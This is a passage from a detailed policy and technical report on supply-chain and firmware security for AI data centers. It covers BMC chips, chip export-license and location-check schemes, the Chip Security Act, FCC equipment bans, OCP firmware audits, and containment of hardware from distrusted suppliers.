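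They call BMCs a "soft underbelly" of AI server security. They say ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of the world's BMC chips, and they want an American alternative. They expect the Chinese government to target ASPEED but give no evidence that it has succeeded. A compromise of ASPEED would be serious because its chips contain the first code a BMC runs. But server makers and firmware companies usually write and sign the rest of the code, so replacing the chip would solve only part of the problem.

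The public version blacks out what an attacker could do with a BMC and most of the proposed short-term remedies. The redactions may be sensible for security, but they prevent readers from checking those claims. Harris and Harris state that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back doors, but they link to a television news report rather than a technical inspection. The US government diverted a Chinese-made transformer to a national laboratory in 2019 but has not published what it found.

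*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article in TIME by Perrigo, also reports two incidents that the brothers heard about from officials and data center operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a large US company's AI data center. In the other, an attack on an unnamed component could have shut down a similar site for months if it had succeeded. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither mentions firmware. The report also describes a physical attack, costing about $20,000, that could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months.

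No public evidence shows that a government has put malicious firmware in an AI cluster through a supplier, an insider or an intercepted shipment. There is better evidence that American AI data centers contain Chinese parts. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) lists circuit boards from Victory Giant, optical transceivers (which connect fiber cables to switches) from Innolight, and liquid-cooling equipment from Lingyi iTech and Feilong. The risk differs between these parts, partly because a transceiver runs firmware and a bare circuit board doesn't.

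Chinese state hackers have also prepared to disrupt American infrastructure. CISA reported in 2024 that a group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some US communications, energy, transportation and water networks for at least five years. The American Security Project says the FBI found about 200 compromised organizations. The intrusions are strong evidence of intent, but the hackers broke in over networks and did not need a supplier's help.

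### China's questions about the H20

Chinese buyers can apply the same argument to American suppliers. NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, to comply with US limits on exports to China. On July 31, 2025, shortly after the US government allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible back doors in the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

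NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, which are built-in ways to turn a device off remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He contrasted it with a phone's remote-wipe feature, which the owner controls.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this denial, and outsiders cannot fully check it because most of the firmware is closed. A Chinese supplier's denial has the same weakness. Chinese officials also had a motive besides security, since they wanted companies to buy domestic chips. No one has shown that the H20 contained a back door, but a buyer who accepts the argument about compelled signers for Chinese firmware must also accept it for American firmware.

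### How signed firmware could enforce a license

Some researchers want to use the supplier's control over firmware to enforce export rules. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes an accelerator that works only with a current license from a regulator:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number.
2. The regulator signs a small file that contains this number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the steps in which a chip works.
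3. The chip checks the signature and the identity number, and makes sure the license number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It permanently records the license number, starts work and counts down the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An accelerator running at 1.8 billion cycles per second would use them up in about six and a half days. The owner can bring in licenses on a disk, so the method also works in a cluster with no internet connection.

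The chip has to record which licenses it has used, or the owner could keep loading the same one. Write-once fuses can store this record securely, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could run for five years only if each license lasted at least 18 days. In the simplest version, the owner also loses the rest of a license whenever the chip loses power.

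The design depends on secure boot, which stops an owner from installing firmware that ignores licenses, and on a rollback counter, which stops the owner from returning to a version from before the scheme. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 has both. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key or remove the license check. Petrie therefore warns about stolen keys and about employees of the chip maker who might introduce a back door. An owner with good equipment might also tamper with a chip, but would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips.

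Petrie did not test the design on a chip, but estimated that a working demonstration would take about three months and a more robust version six. New hardware with stronger protection would take two to four years.

Buyers abroad have good reasons to object. The regulator could stop a cluster by not renewing its licenses, and Petrie suggests that regulators could withhold licenses more widely if a dangerous AI capability appeared. A later firmware update could add more detailed controls over what the chip does. For chips already sold, Petrie proposes that governments compel the update if they can. A foreign buyer would see this as a government forcing the firmware's signer to change a device after it has been inspected. The license scheme would be public, unlike a secret back door, but it would give a foreign government the same power to shut down a cluster.

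### How a location check works

A location check asks for less than a license, because it can report that a chip has moved without being able to turn it off. One method measures how quickly the chip replies. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

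If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away by fiber, or 1,500 kilometers if the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in the Chinese island province of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometers away.

Extra delay can make a chip look farther away but never closer, so the method also stops an owner from forwarding the question to a chip in another country, which ordinary attestation does not detect. An owner who extracted the chip's signing key could still defeat the method by keeping the key in Singapore and moving the chip. A slow reply can also come from either a smuggled chip or a busy network.

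The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says they protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is reasonable for the measurement, which gives a region rather than an address. It is less convincing for the firmware that responds to the check, because the buyer usually can't read it or prevent a later version from reporting more. The fund also argues that the checks would let the US government approve more exports, since it could tell whether chips had stayed where they were supposed to.

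The check needs a network connection, which is a problem for the most secure clusters. An isolated facility of the kind the SL5 standard describes would have to open a route through its boundary to answer an outside server.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require such checks on exported AI chips. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

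The requirement has become more flexible. An August 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required a chip to have a location verification mechanism before it left the country. The March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware or hardware mechanisms, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that owners could move incriminating items off-site before a scheduled audit, and argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice.

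Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options in the bill: inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. None of them would turn a chip off. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA staff had privately said they could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions, and Foster has nothing in writing.

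The bill is close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The package also includes two related bills, one of which, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class accelerators to China for at least 18 months. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the House text includes all three measures and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

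### The FCC's Covered List

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) takes a different approach by restricting foreign equipment entering the country. Most electronic devices need its approval because they emit radio energy, even if unintentionally. Equipment on its Covered List cannot get this approval, so suppliers cannot import or sell new models. Models the FCC approved earlier can usually stay on the market, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

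The list originally named particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025, the FCC began adding whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones. Security agencies decide what poses a risk, and the FCC must act on their findings. The table shows the main equipment restrictions that followed in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Restricted equipment | Likely effect on an AI cluster |
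|---|---|---|
| March 23 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Almost none, because the ban covers devices meant mainly for homes |
| July 28 | Foreign-made advanced robots | Only on sites that use such robots |
| July 28, narrowed August 20 | Foreign-made inverters that have a network connection and can feed the grid | On some solar and battery systems |
| October 13 | Devices with certain logic-bearing components from companies on the list | On some network and video surveillance equipment |

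The inverter ban addresses the same fear as the Reuters story. The July notice from the FCC (2026) quotes security agencies' warning that foreign companies could turn inverters off, and that foreign governments could use them for remote access. It doesn't cite a confirmed attack.

In August, the FCC (2026) exempted inverters that cannot feed the grid, because the Department of War considers their risks local and generally manageable. An ordinary data center UPS therefore appears to be exempt. The exemption makes sense for protecting the grid, but a local power failure is the very risk that concerns the owner of an AI cluster.

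The ban also uses the place of manufacture as a stand-in for who controls the firmware. An inverter can count as American if a company builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. This test doesn't cover who writes or signs the firmware, so an inverter that passes could still get its updates from abroad.

The FCC still lets inverters and robots it had already approved receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. Blocking updates would leave known flaws unfixed, but a supplier could be compelled to send malicious code in an update. Known flaws are probably the greater danger for most devices.

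The October rule covers logic-bearing components inside a product, which are roughly parts that can run code. According to Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup*, the rule applies wherever the finished device was made, but only if the component's maker could not get approval for that type of device itself. The FCC soon used the rule to block two products with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Manufacturers may find it hard to comply because no central list names every company whose components trigger the ban. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* that the agency also voted in late October to restrict who may test equipment.

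The law firm's earlier alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, mentions the Covered List as an example of bans on equipment used in data centers. But no category in the table covers BMCs as such, and ASPEED is not on the list.

### The case against blanket bans

Supporters of stricter rules think the FCC should go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) points out that thousands of approved devices with components from listed companies remain in use across the country. A ban on new models does not affect these devices.

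Critics object to the cost and breadth of the category bans. Project DISCO, a site run by the technology industry association CCIA, cites the association's estimate that restrictions based on place of manufacture could cost about $4.4 billion over five years, and argues that equipment from allied countries poses less risk. The association represents companies that would pay these costs, but its point about allies is fair, since the bans apply to every foreign country unless a product gets an exemption. Exemptions require a company to commit to moving production to the United States, which suggests that the bans also serve industrial policy. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) also describes the bans as industrial policy and notes that they are hard to reverse in court. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) considers the router ban less targeted than the FCC's earlier measures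 against Huawei and ZTE and more vulnerable to legal challenge.

Bans can also make a data center less reliable. Transformers and other power equipment already have long waiting times, and excluding the largest producer would make the waits longer. A site that can't get spare parts may stay offline longer after an ordinary failure.

American suppliers can also make serious mistakes. The first BMC flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities was a Redfish login bypass in firmware from AMI, a US company. A ban on foreign equipment would not have kept that flaw out of a cluster, and a Chinese agency could have exploited it as easily as a flaw in Chinese firmware.

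Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, in *Electrotech Moneyball*, propose a more selective policy for the power grid. They would require tight domestic control over the networked systems that make decisions, such as inverter firmware and battery management software. Buyers could get a middle group of parts from allied suppliers and, with suitable safeguards, simple hardware from anywhere. They reason that an attacker can send malicious commands to a battery's controller but not to its cells.

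The same approach would suit an AI cluster, with the strictest rules for BMCs, power-shelf controllers and coolant controllers, and few rules for racks, cables and pipes. The weakness is that someone has to confirm that a simple part really is simple, because a battery with an undocumented radio would look like ordinary hardware on a purchase order.

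## Checking and containing hardware from a distrusted supplier

An operator may have to buy from a supplier it distrusts because nobody else makes the part or can deliver it in time. The operator can still examine the device, control which firmware runs on it, and limit the harm a malicious device could do. Suppose the operator needs 10,000 network cards, each with its own processor and firmware. The supplier signs the firmware, and the operator fears a hostile government could order the supplier to add a back door.

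| Measure | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | Old libraries with published flaws | Anything the supplier leaves off the list |
| Analysis of the firmware binary | Built-in passwords, missing length checks, unexplained network addresses | Code that analysts cannot unpack |
| Source review with a repeatable build | Hidden functions, and an image that doesn't match its source | Well-disguised flaws, and code fixed inside the chip |
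| Independent audit | Flaws that take a specialist to recognize | Later versions that nobody audits |
| Physical inspection of samples | Extra chips and radios | Changes inside a chip, and cards outside the sample |
| Tests on arrival | The wrong firmware, unexpected traffic | Functions that wait for a trigger |

### Component lists, binaries and source code

A component list, or software bill of materials, names the libraries in a firmware image. When researchers publish a flaw in a library, the operator can search its lists and quickly find which devices contain that library. But the supplier writes the list, and the list doesn't show what each component does. The infected release of XZ Utils, for example, would have appeared under its correct name and version. Even an honest supplier's version labels can mislead. In a 2025 build of Intel's BMC firmware, Moore found a web service that was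 still labeled version 0.0.1 from December 2015.

The operator can check the list without the supplier's help by unpacking the firmware and examining the machine code. The difficulty varies widely. Moore's team recovered 168 complete file systems from 282 firmware versions, but none for seven of the 40 suppliers. HPE's iLO 4 firmware had no file system, and a standard analysis tool reported about 672 functions that did not exist. The team had to rebuild the image section by section before the tool worked. In mid-July, the team still listed as blocked 273 of the 313 leads it was tracking. If the network card's supplier encrypts its firmware, the operator should make an unencrypted copy a condition of purchase.

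Binary analysis can't establish whether a supplier introduced a flaw deliberately. For example, in a card that connects APC's power equipment to a network, Moore found a demo password that the login code accepts once someone uploads a certain file. The operator has to block it whether it is a leftover or a deliberate back door.

Source code is much easier to read than machine code, but a dishonest supplier could show reviewers clean source and ship something else. The operator therefore needs a reproducible build, to check that the shipped code matches the reviewed source. The compiler has to be trustworthy too, which is a problem if the card uses an unusual processor and its only compiler comes from the same supplier.

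If the card has 500,000 lines of code, a reviewer who carefully reads 150 lines an hour would need about 3,300 hours, or nearly two person-years, to review it once. At the same speed, the 8.9 million lines of BMC firmware that Matrosov and Pagani measured would take 33 person-years.

### S.A.F.E. and S.O.L.I.D.

Few operators are important enough to a supplier to get its source code. The Open Compute Project launched S.A.F.E. in 2023 so that many customers could rely on one audit. The supplier chooses an approved auditor, agrees on what it will examine, fixes the problems it finds and has the fixes retested. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) defines three scopes:

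| Scope | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| 1 | Source code and design, including secure boot, built-in passwords, memory errors and outdated libraries |
| 2 | Boundaries between parts of the device that should not fully trust each other |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip a check |

An auditor is supposed to assess every production version of the firmware. The auditor signs a short public report that lists the flaws with severity scores and identifies the firmware by its hash, so the operator can check that its cards run the audited image. The auditor must not be controlled by any company it examines or have ties to any firm that sells exploits.

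The supplier still controls much of what buyers learn. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain that S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass or fail result and that the auditor publishes nothing unless the supplier asks. An auditor can refuse to issue a report if the supplier withheld too much information. A missing report could therefore mean that no audit took place, that an audit went badly or that fixes are still in progress. The supplier can also keep individual findings out of the report while it works on them, typically for up to 90 days.

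A buyer who distrusts the supplier should also ask whether the auditor rebuilt the firmware image from the audited source. The main framework document doesn't require a rebuild, and without one the buyer has only the supplier's word that that source produced the firmware on the card.

Audits find flaws when developers cooperate. NCC Group's audit of Caliptra identified 26 vulnerabilities, and Caliptra's developers wanted them found. A supplier hiding a back door would try to steer auditors away from it.

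S.A.F.E. describes how to audit a device but doesn't specify which protections it must have. The Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D. v1.0 in January 2026 to fill that gap. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, sets out five main rules for firmware:

| Rule | Benefit for the operator of the network card |
|---|---|
| The card checks a post-quantum signature before installing or running firmware | Outsiders cannot install their own firmware |
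| A root of trust measures the firmware again at every reload and reports through SPDM 1.5 or later | The operator can see which firmware and settings the card uses |
| The card refuses older versions | An attacker cannot bring back a repaired flaw |
| Nothing can write to the firmware after start-up | An intruder on the running host cannot leave an implant in the card |
| Staff can restore damaged firmware remotely | An attacker cannot disable 10,000 cards for weeks |

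S.O.L.I.D. also requires hardware limits on temperature, clock speed and power, which address the kind of damage PMFault caused. Its stricter rules on physical attacks apply to the root of trust in servers, accelerators and switches. According to Semiconductor Engineering, network cards must meet only the general and networking rules. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* says that suppliers declare their own compliance, which auditors then review.

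These five rules protect the card from almost everyone except its supplier, who could follow them all and still sign a back door. The Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats* has the same gap. It recommends signature checks and attestation against unauthorized network-card firmware, but a supplier's own back door would count as authorized. S.O.L.I.D. mentions two measures that would restrain a supplier, a public signing log and a second signature from the customer, but it calls them preferable and doesn't require them.

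### Samples and tests on arrival

Technicians physically inspect a card by comparing it with its circuit diagrams and board layouts, which S.A.F.E. auditors also request. They use a microscope and X-rays to look for an extra chip, a radio or an unexplained connection to the flash chip. If the supplier designed an implant into the product, the drawings may show it under a harmless-sounding name, so inspection is better at finding changes made after the card left the factory.

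Inspecting all 10,000 cards this way would take too long, so the operator has to pick a random sample:

chance of finding an altered card = 1 − (1 − share altered)^(cards inspected)

| Altered cards out of 10,000 | Inspect 100 | Inspect 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% |

The table assumes that technicians never overlook an altered card, so the real chances of finding one are lower. Sampling works well against an attacker who alters many cards but poorly against one who alters a few. The operator can make targeting harder by buying through a distributor, choosing cards at random from its stock and not telling the supplier which ones are for the AI cluster.

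Unlike physical inspection, some tests are quick enough to run on every card. In the cloud design by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, a new server first enters an "airlock", an isolated network where software checks its firmware. The server then either joins the customer's other machines or goes into a rejected group. The network cards could go through a similar process:

1. Staff put the cards in test servers on an isolated network.
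2. For a sample, they read the flash chip with an external tool, because malicious firmware could falsify a reading that the card itself provides. For the rest, they rely on attestation.
3. They compare the hashes with that of the audited image and reinstall that image on every card.
4. They run realistic work for several days, record all traffic and check a few cards for radio signals.

Ruiloba Portilla mentions another safeguard for shipping: a machine will not start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This can stop someone who intercepts the shipment from starting the machine, but it does not protect against the manufacturer.

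As with trials of updates, several days of testing won't expose an implant that waits for a later date or an unusual packet.

### Controlling which firmware runs

An operator that replaces the supplier's firmware with its own build no longer has to trust the supplier's code or its later updates. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues did this for server start-up firmware with LinuxBoot, a small open-source alternative. Their builds are repeatable, so a customer can read the source and confirm that a rented server runs it. But the researchers found that even major cloud providers often have to install large closed-source files signed by the hardware maker. Where they could not replace this firmware, they used it only long enough to load their own.

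Replacing the firmware is harder on a network card. Open firmware seldom exists for these cards, and a card with secure boot normally rejects firmware that its supplier hasn't signed. An operator that wants to be able to replace the firmware has to negotiate this before the supplier makes the cards.

Dual signing, which CHIPS Alliance describes for Caliptra, is a less demanding option. If the network card required signatures from both the supplier and the operator, the supplier could not load new code until the operator had examined and signed it. Dual signing doesn't help if the operator misses a back door in the code it signs. It also relies on the supplier's own chip to check the operator's signature, and a malicious chip could skip that check.

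A separate chip from another supplier can check the card's firmware instead. Like Google's Titan, it sits between the card's processor and the flash chip that holds the firmware. The operator approves firmware images and loads their hashes onto the checking chip, which keeps the card from starting with any other image. The checking chip can also block writes to the flash chip, so that the card cannot change its own firmware.

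A checking chip can verify only code that passes through it. It cannot check code in the card processor's read-only memory, code in storage inside that processor, or code that a driver on the host loads later. Someone also has to design a card with room for the chip. The operator could ask the distrusted supplier to do this, but would then have to confirm that the wiring offers no way around the check.

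### OpenBMC as a test of open code

Skilled researchers closely examined OpenBMC, an open firmware project, in 2026, and the results don't show that open code has fewer flaws. Many server makers use OpenBMC, so this examination is a good test of the argument supporters often make that open firmware is safer because anyone can inspect it.

runZero lists both OpenBMC and closed firmware as affected by its new findings. In one OpenBMC flaw, Moore found that the login code could check a user's proof against a default key in the program instead of the account's password. Google researchers had found a different login bypass in OpenBMC's IPMI service in 2021, with a severity of 10 out of 10. That discovery should have drawn attention to the rest of the login code, but Moore counts no further published finding there before his own project. Anyone could have read the code, but few people with the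 right skills seem to have done so.

IBM, which uses its own build of OpenBMC in its Power servers, has announced three more flaws with 2026 catalogue numbers:

- **CVE-2026-7868:** The web interface did not properly check what a user was allowed to do, so a read-only user could become an administrator (IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868*). Monitoring programs often have read-only accounts, so operators should protect those passwords too.
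- **CVE-2026-7254:** The web service did not properly check a quantity in its input, so a stranger could disrupt it without logging in (IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254*). Even a service that requires a login has to treat numbers from strangers as hostile.
- **CVE-2026-18849:** A flaw in the update process let an administrator run arbitrary code under certain conditions (Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18849* (2026)). An attacker with a stolen administrator login could use it to gain deeper control.

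IBM's notices don't make clear whether these mistakes are in the shared OpenBMC code or in IBM's own changes. Counting flaws would not settle the comparison with closed firmware either. OpenBMC is not among the eight names with the most confirmed findings in Moore's project, but those counts depend on which products the team had and how long it spent on each.

Open code lets the operator search for a back door, rebuild the image and remove IPMI completely without the supplier's help. The operator can also install a fix as soon as the developers publish it, without waiting for a server maker to adapt it. Attackers can read the same fix, so an operator that builds its own firmware needs staff who can test and install urgent fixes quickly. A product "based on OpenBMC" may contain closed additions, and then the public source is not enough to rebuild it.

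### Containing the card

All of these checks can miss a back door, so the operator should set up the servers as if the network card were malicious.

A network card normally reads and writes the host's memory directly. An IOMMU, a unit in the host's processor, can limit the card to approved areas. If a host has one terabyte of memory and the IOMMU limits the card to 256 megabytes of buffers, the card can reach about 0.02% of the total. Hummel's rules require the IOMMU to be fully on, not in "passthrough" mode, which lets every request through.

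This limit is harder to enforce in AI clusters, because network cards often read results straight from an accelerator's memory to save time. If a switch inside the server connects the two devices directly, this traffic may bypass the IOMMU, so the operator has to check that route separately. The memory the card is allowed to read can also contain valuable data, such as parts of a model being sent to another server.

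To protect this data from the card, the processor or accelerator has to encrypt it before the card receives it. Two common kinds of encryption don't do this. S.O.L.I.D. requires network cards to support encrypted network traffic, but a card that does the encrypting has to receive the data unencrypted. Encrypting the PCIe link between the card and the processor protects against someone tapping the connection, but the card decrypts the data at its end.

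Encryption outside the card can slow programs considerably. In 2019, Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues found that their full set of protections, including encrypted network and storage traffic, barely slowed many programs that moved little data. The protections slowed data-heavy programs by about 30%, and the slowdown reached about 200% for some applications. Training moves a lot of data between accelerators, so operators should measure the slowdown on their own hardware. If the encryption also authenticates each message, the receiver will detect any change the card makes, but the card can still delay or drop messages.

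A card that reads a secret still needs a way to send it out. The network between accelerators rarely needs an outside connection, and its switches can discard packets to unknown destinations. These switches should come from a different supplier, or one company could control both the card sending the data and the switch meant to block it. Moore found that some BMCs mishandle false replies from components, so the operator should disable the card's connection to the BMC if the server can work without it.

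Mixing suppliers can help or hurt, depending on the arrangement. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 10% chance of being malicious:

| Arrangement | Chance that stolen data is readable |
|---|---|
| One supplier's card handles unencrypted data | 10% |
| Data passes through one supplier's encryption device, then the other's card | 1% |
| Half the servers use each supplier's card, without encryption | 19% for at least some data |

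The last arrangement is worse for secrecy but better for recovery. If one supplier disabled all its cards, a training run across the whole cluster would stop, but the operator could restart it at a smaller scale on the other half of the cluster. None of the containment measures can stop a card from failing on command, so the operator also needs spares from another supplier.

An optical transceiver with its own firmware is easier to contain. It converts electrical signals to light and has no access to the host's memory, so containing it doesn't require an IOMMU. Encrypting data before it reaches the transceiver protects the contents, and the main remaining risk is that the transceiver stops working or corrupts the signal.

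### Tampering in the silicon

Most of the checks above would not detect a back door in the chip's circuits. Hashes and signatures verify stored code, which the attacker has not changed. Attestation would report the correct firmware, and an X-ray of the board would not show an altered circuit among billions of transistors.

Ordinary tests are also unlikely to trigger a hidden circuit. If the circuit activates only when the card receives one particular 64-bit number, trying all 2⁶⁴ possibilities at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

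The most demanding audits can look at the chip's design. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) says a Scope 3 audit should ideally include the RTL, the code from which engineers generate the circuits. CHIPS Alliance (2025) reports that auditors have examined Caliptra's RTL as well as its firmware. But an RTL review cannot detect a circuit added later, during layout or manufacturing. To check a finished chip, a laboratory has to remove its layers one by one, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare them with the intended layout. This destroys the chip and provides only indirect evidence about other chips.

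Containment still works against a malicious network chip, because the IOMMU, the encryption and the switch rules don't depend on the chip working as specified. It works much less well against a malicious processor or accelerator, which has to handle the model in unencrypted form. A malicious processor could also bypass its own IOMMU. The operator could then rely only on barriers outside the server, mainly a network with no route out.

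Very few buyers can afford the full procedure. In the previous section's example, one type of compute tray needed 132 new firmware images a year. If each review took 30 person-days, as the Caliptra audit did, reviewing them all would take about 18 people working full-time. Later reviews would be shorter because, as Kondziela and colleagues explain, they focus on what has changed. A large cloud company can pay for this work, demand source code and design its own checking chips, as Google did. Governments can afford to take chips apart, and the SL5 task force at the Institute for Security and Technology has made supply chains one of its working areas.

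Smaller operators mostly depend on published S.A.F.E. reports and may get less information than large customers. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* notes that a supplier can share embargoed findings with its cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement. A smaller operator should therefore prioritize containment. The equipment it already owns often supports the IOMMU and switch rules, which work whether the back door is in the card's firmware or its silicon.
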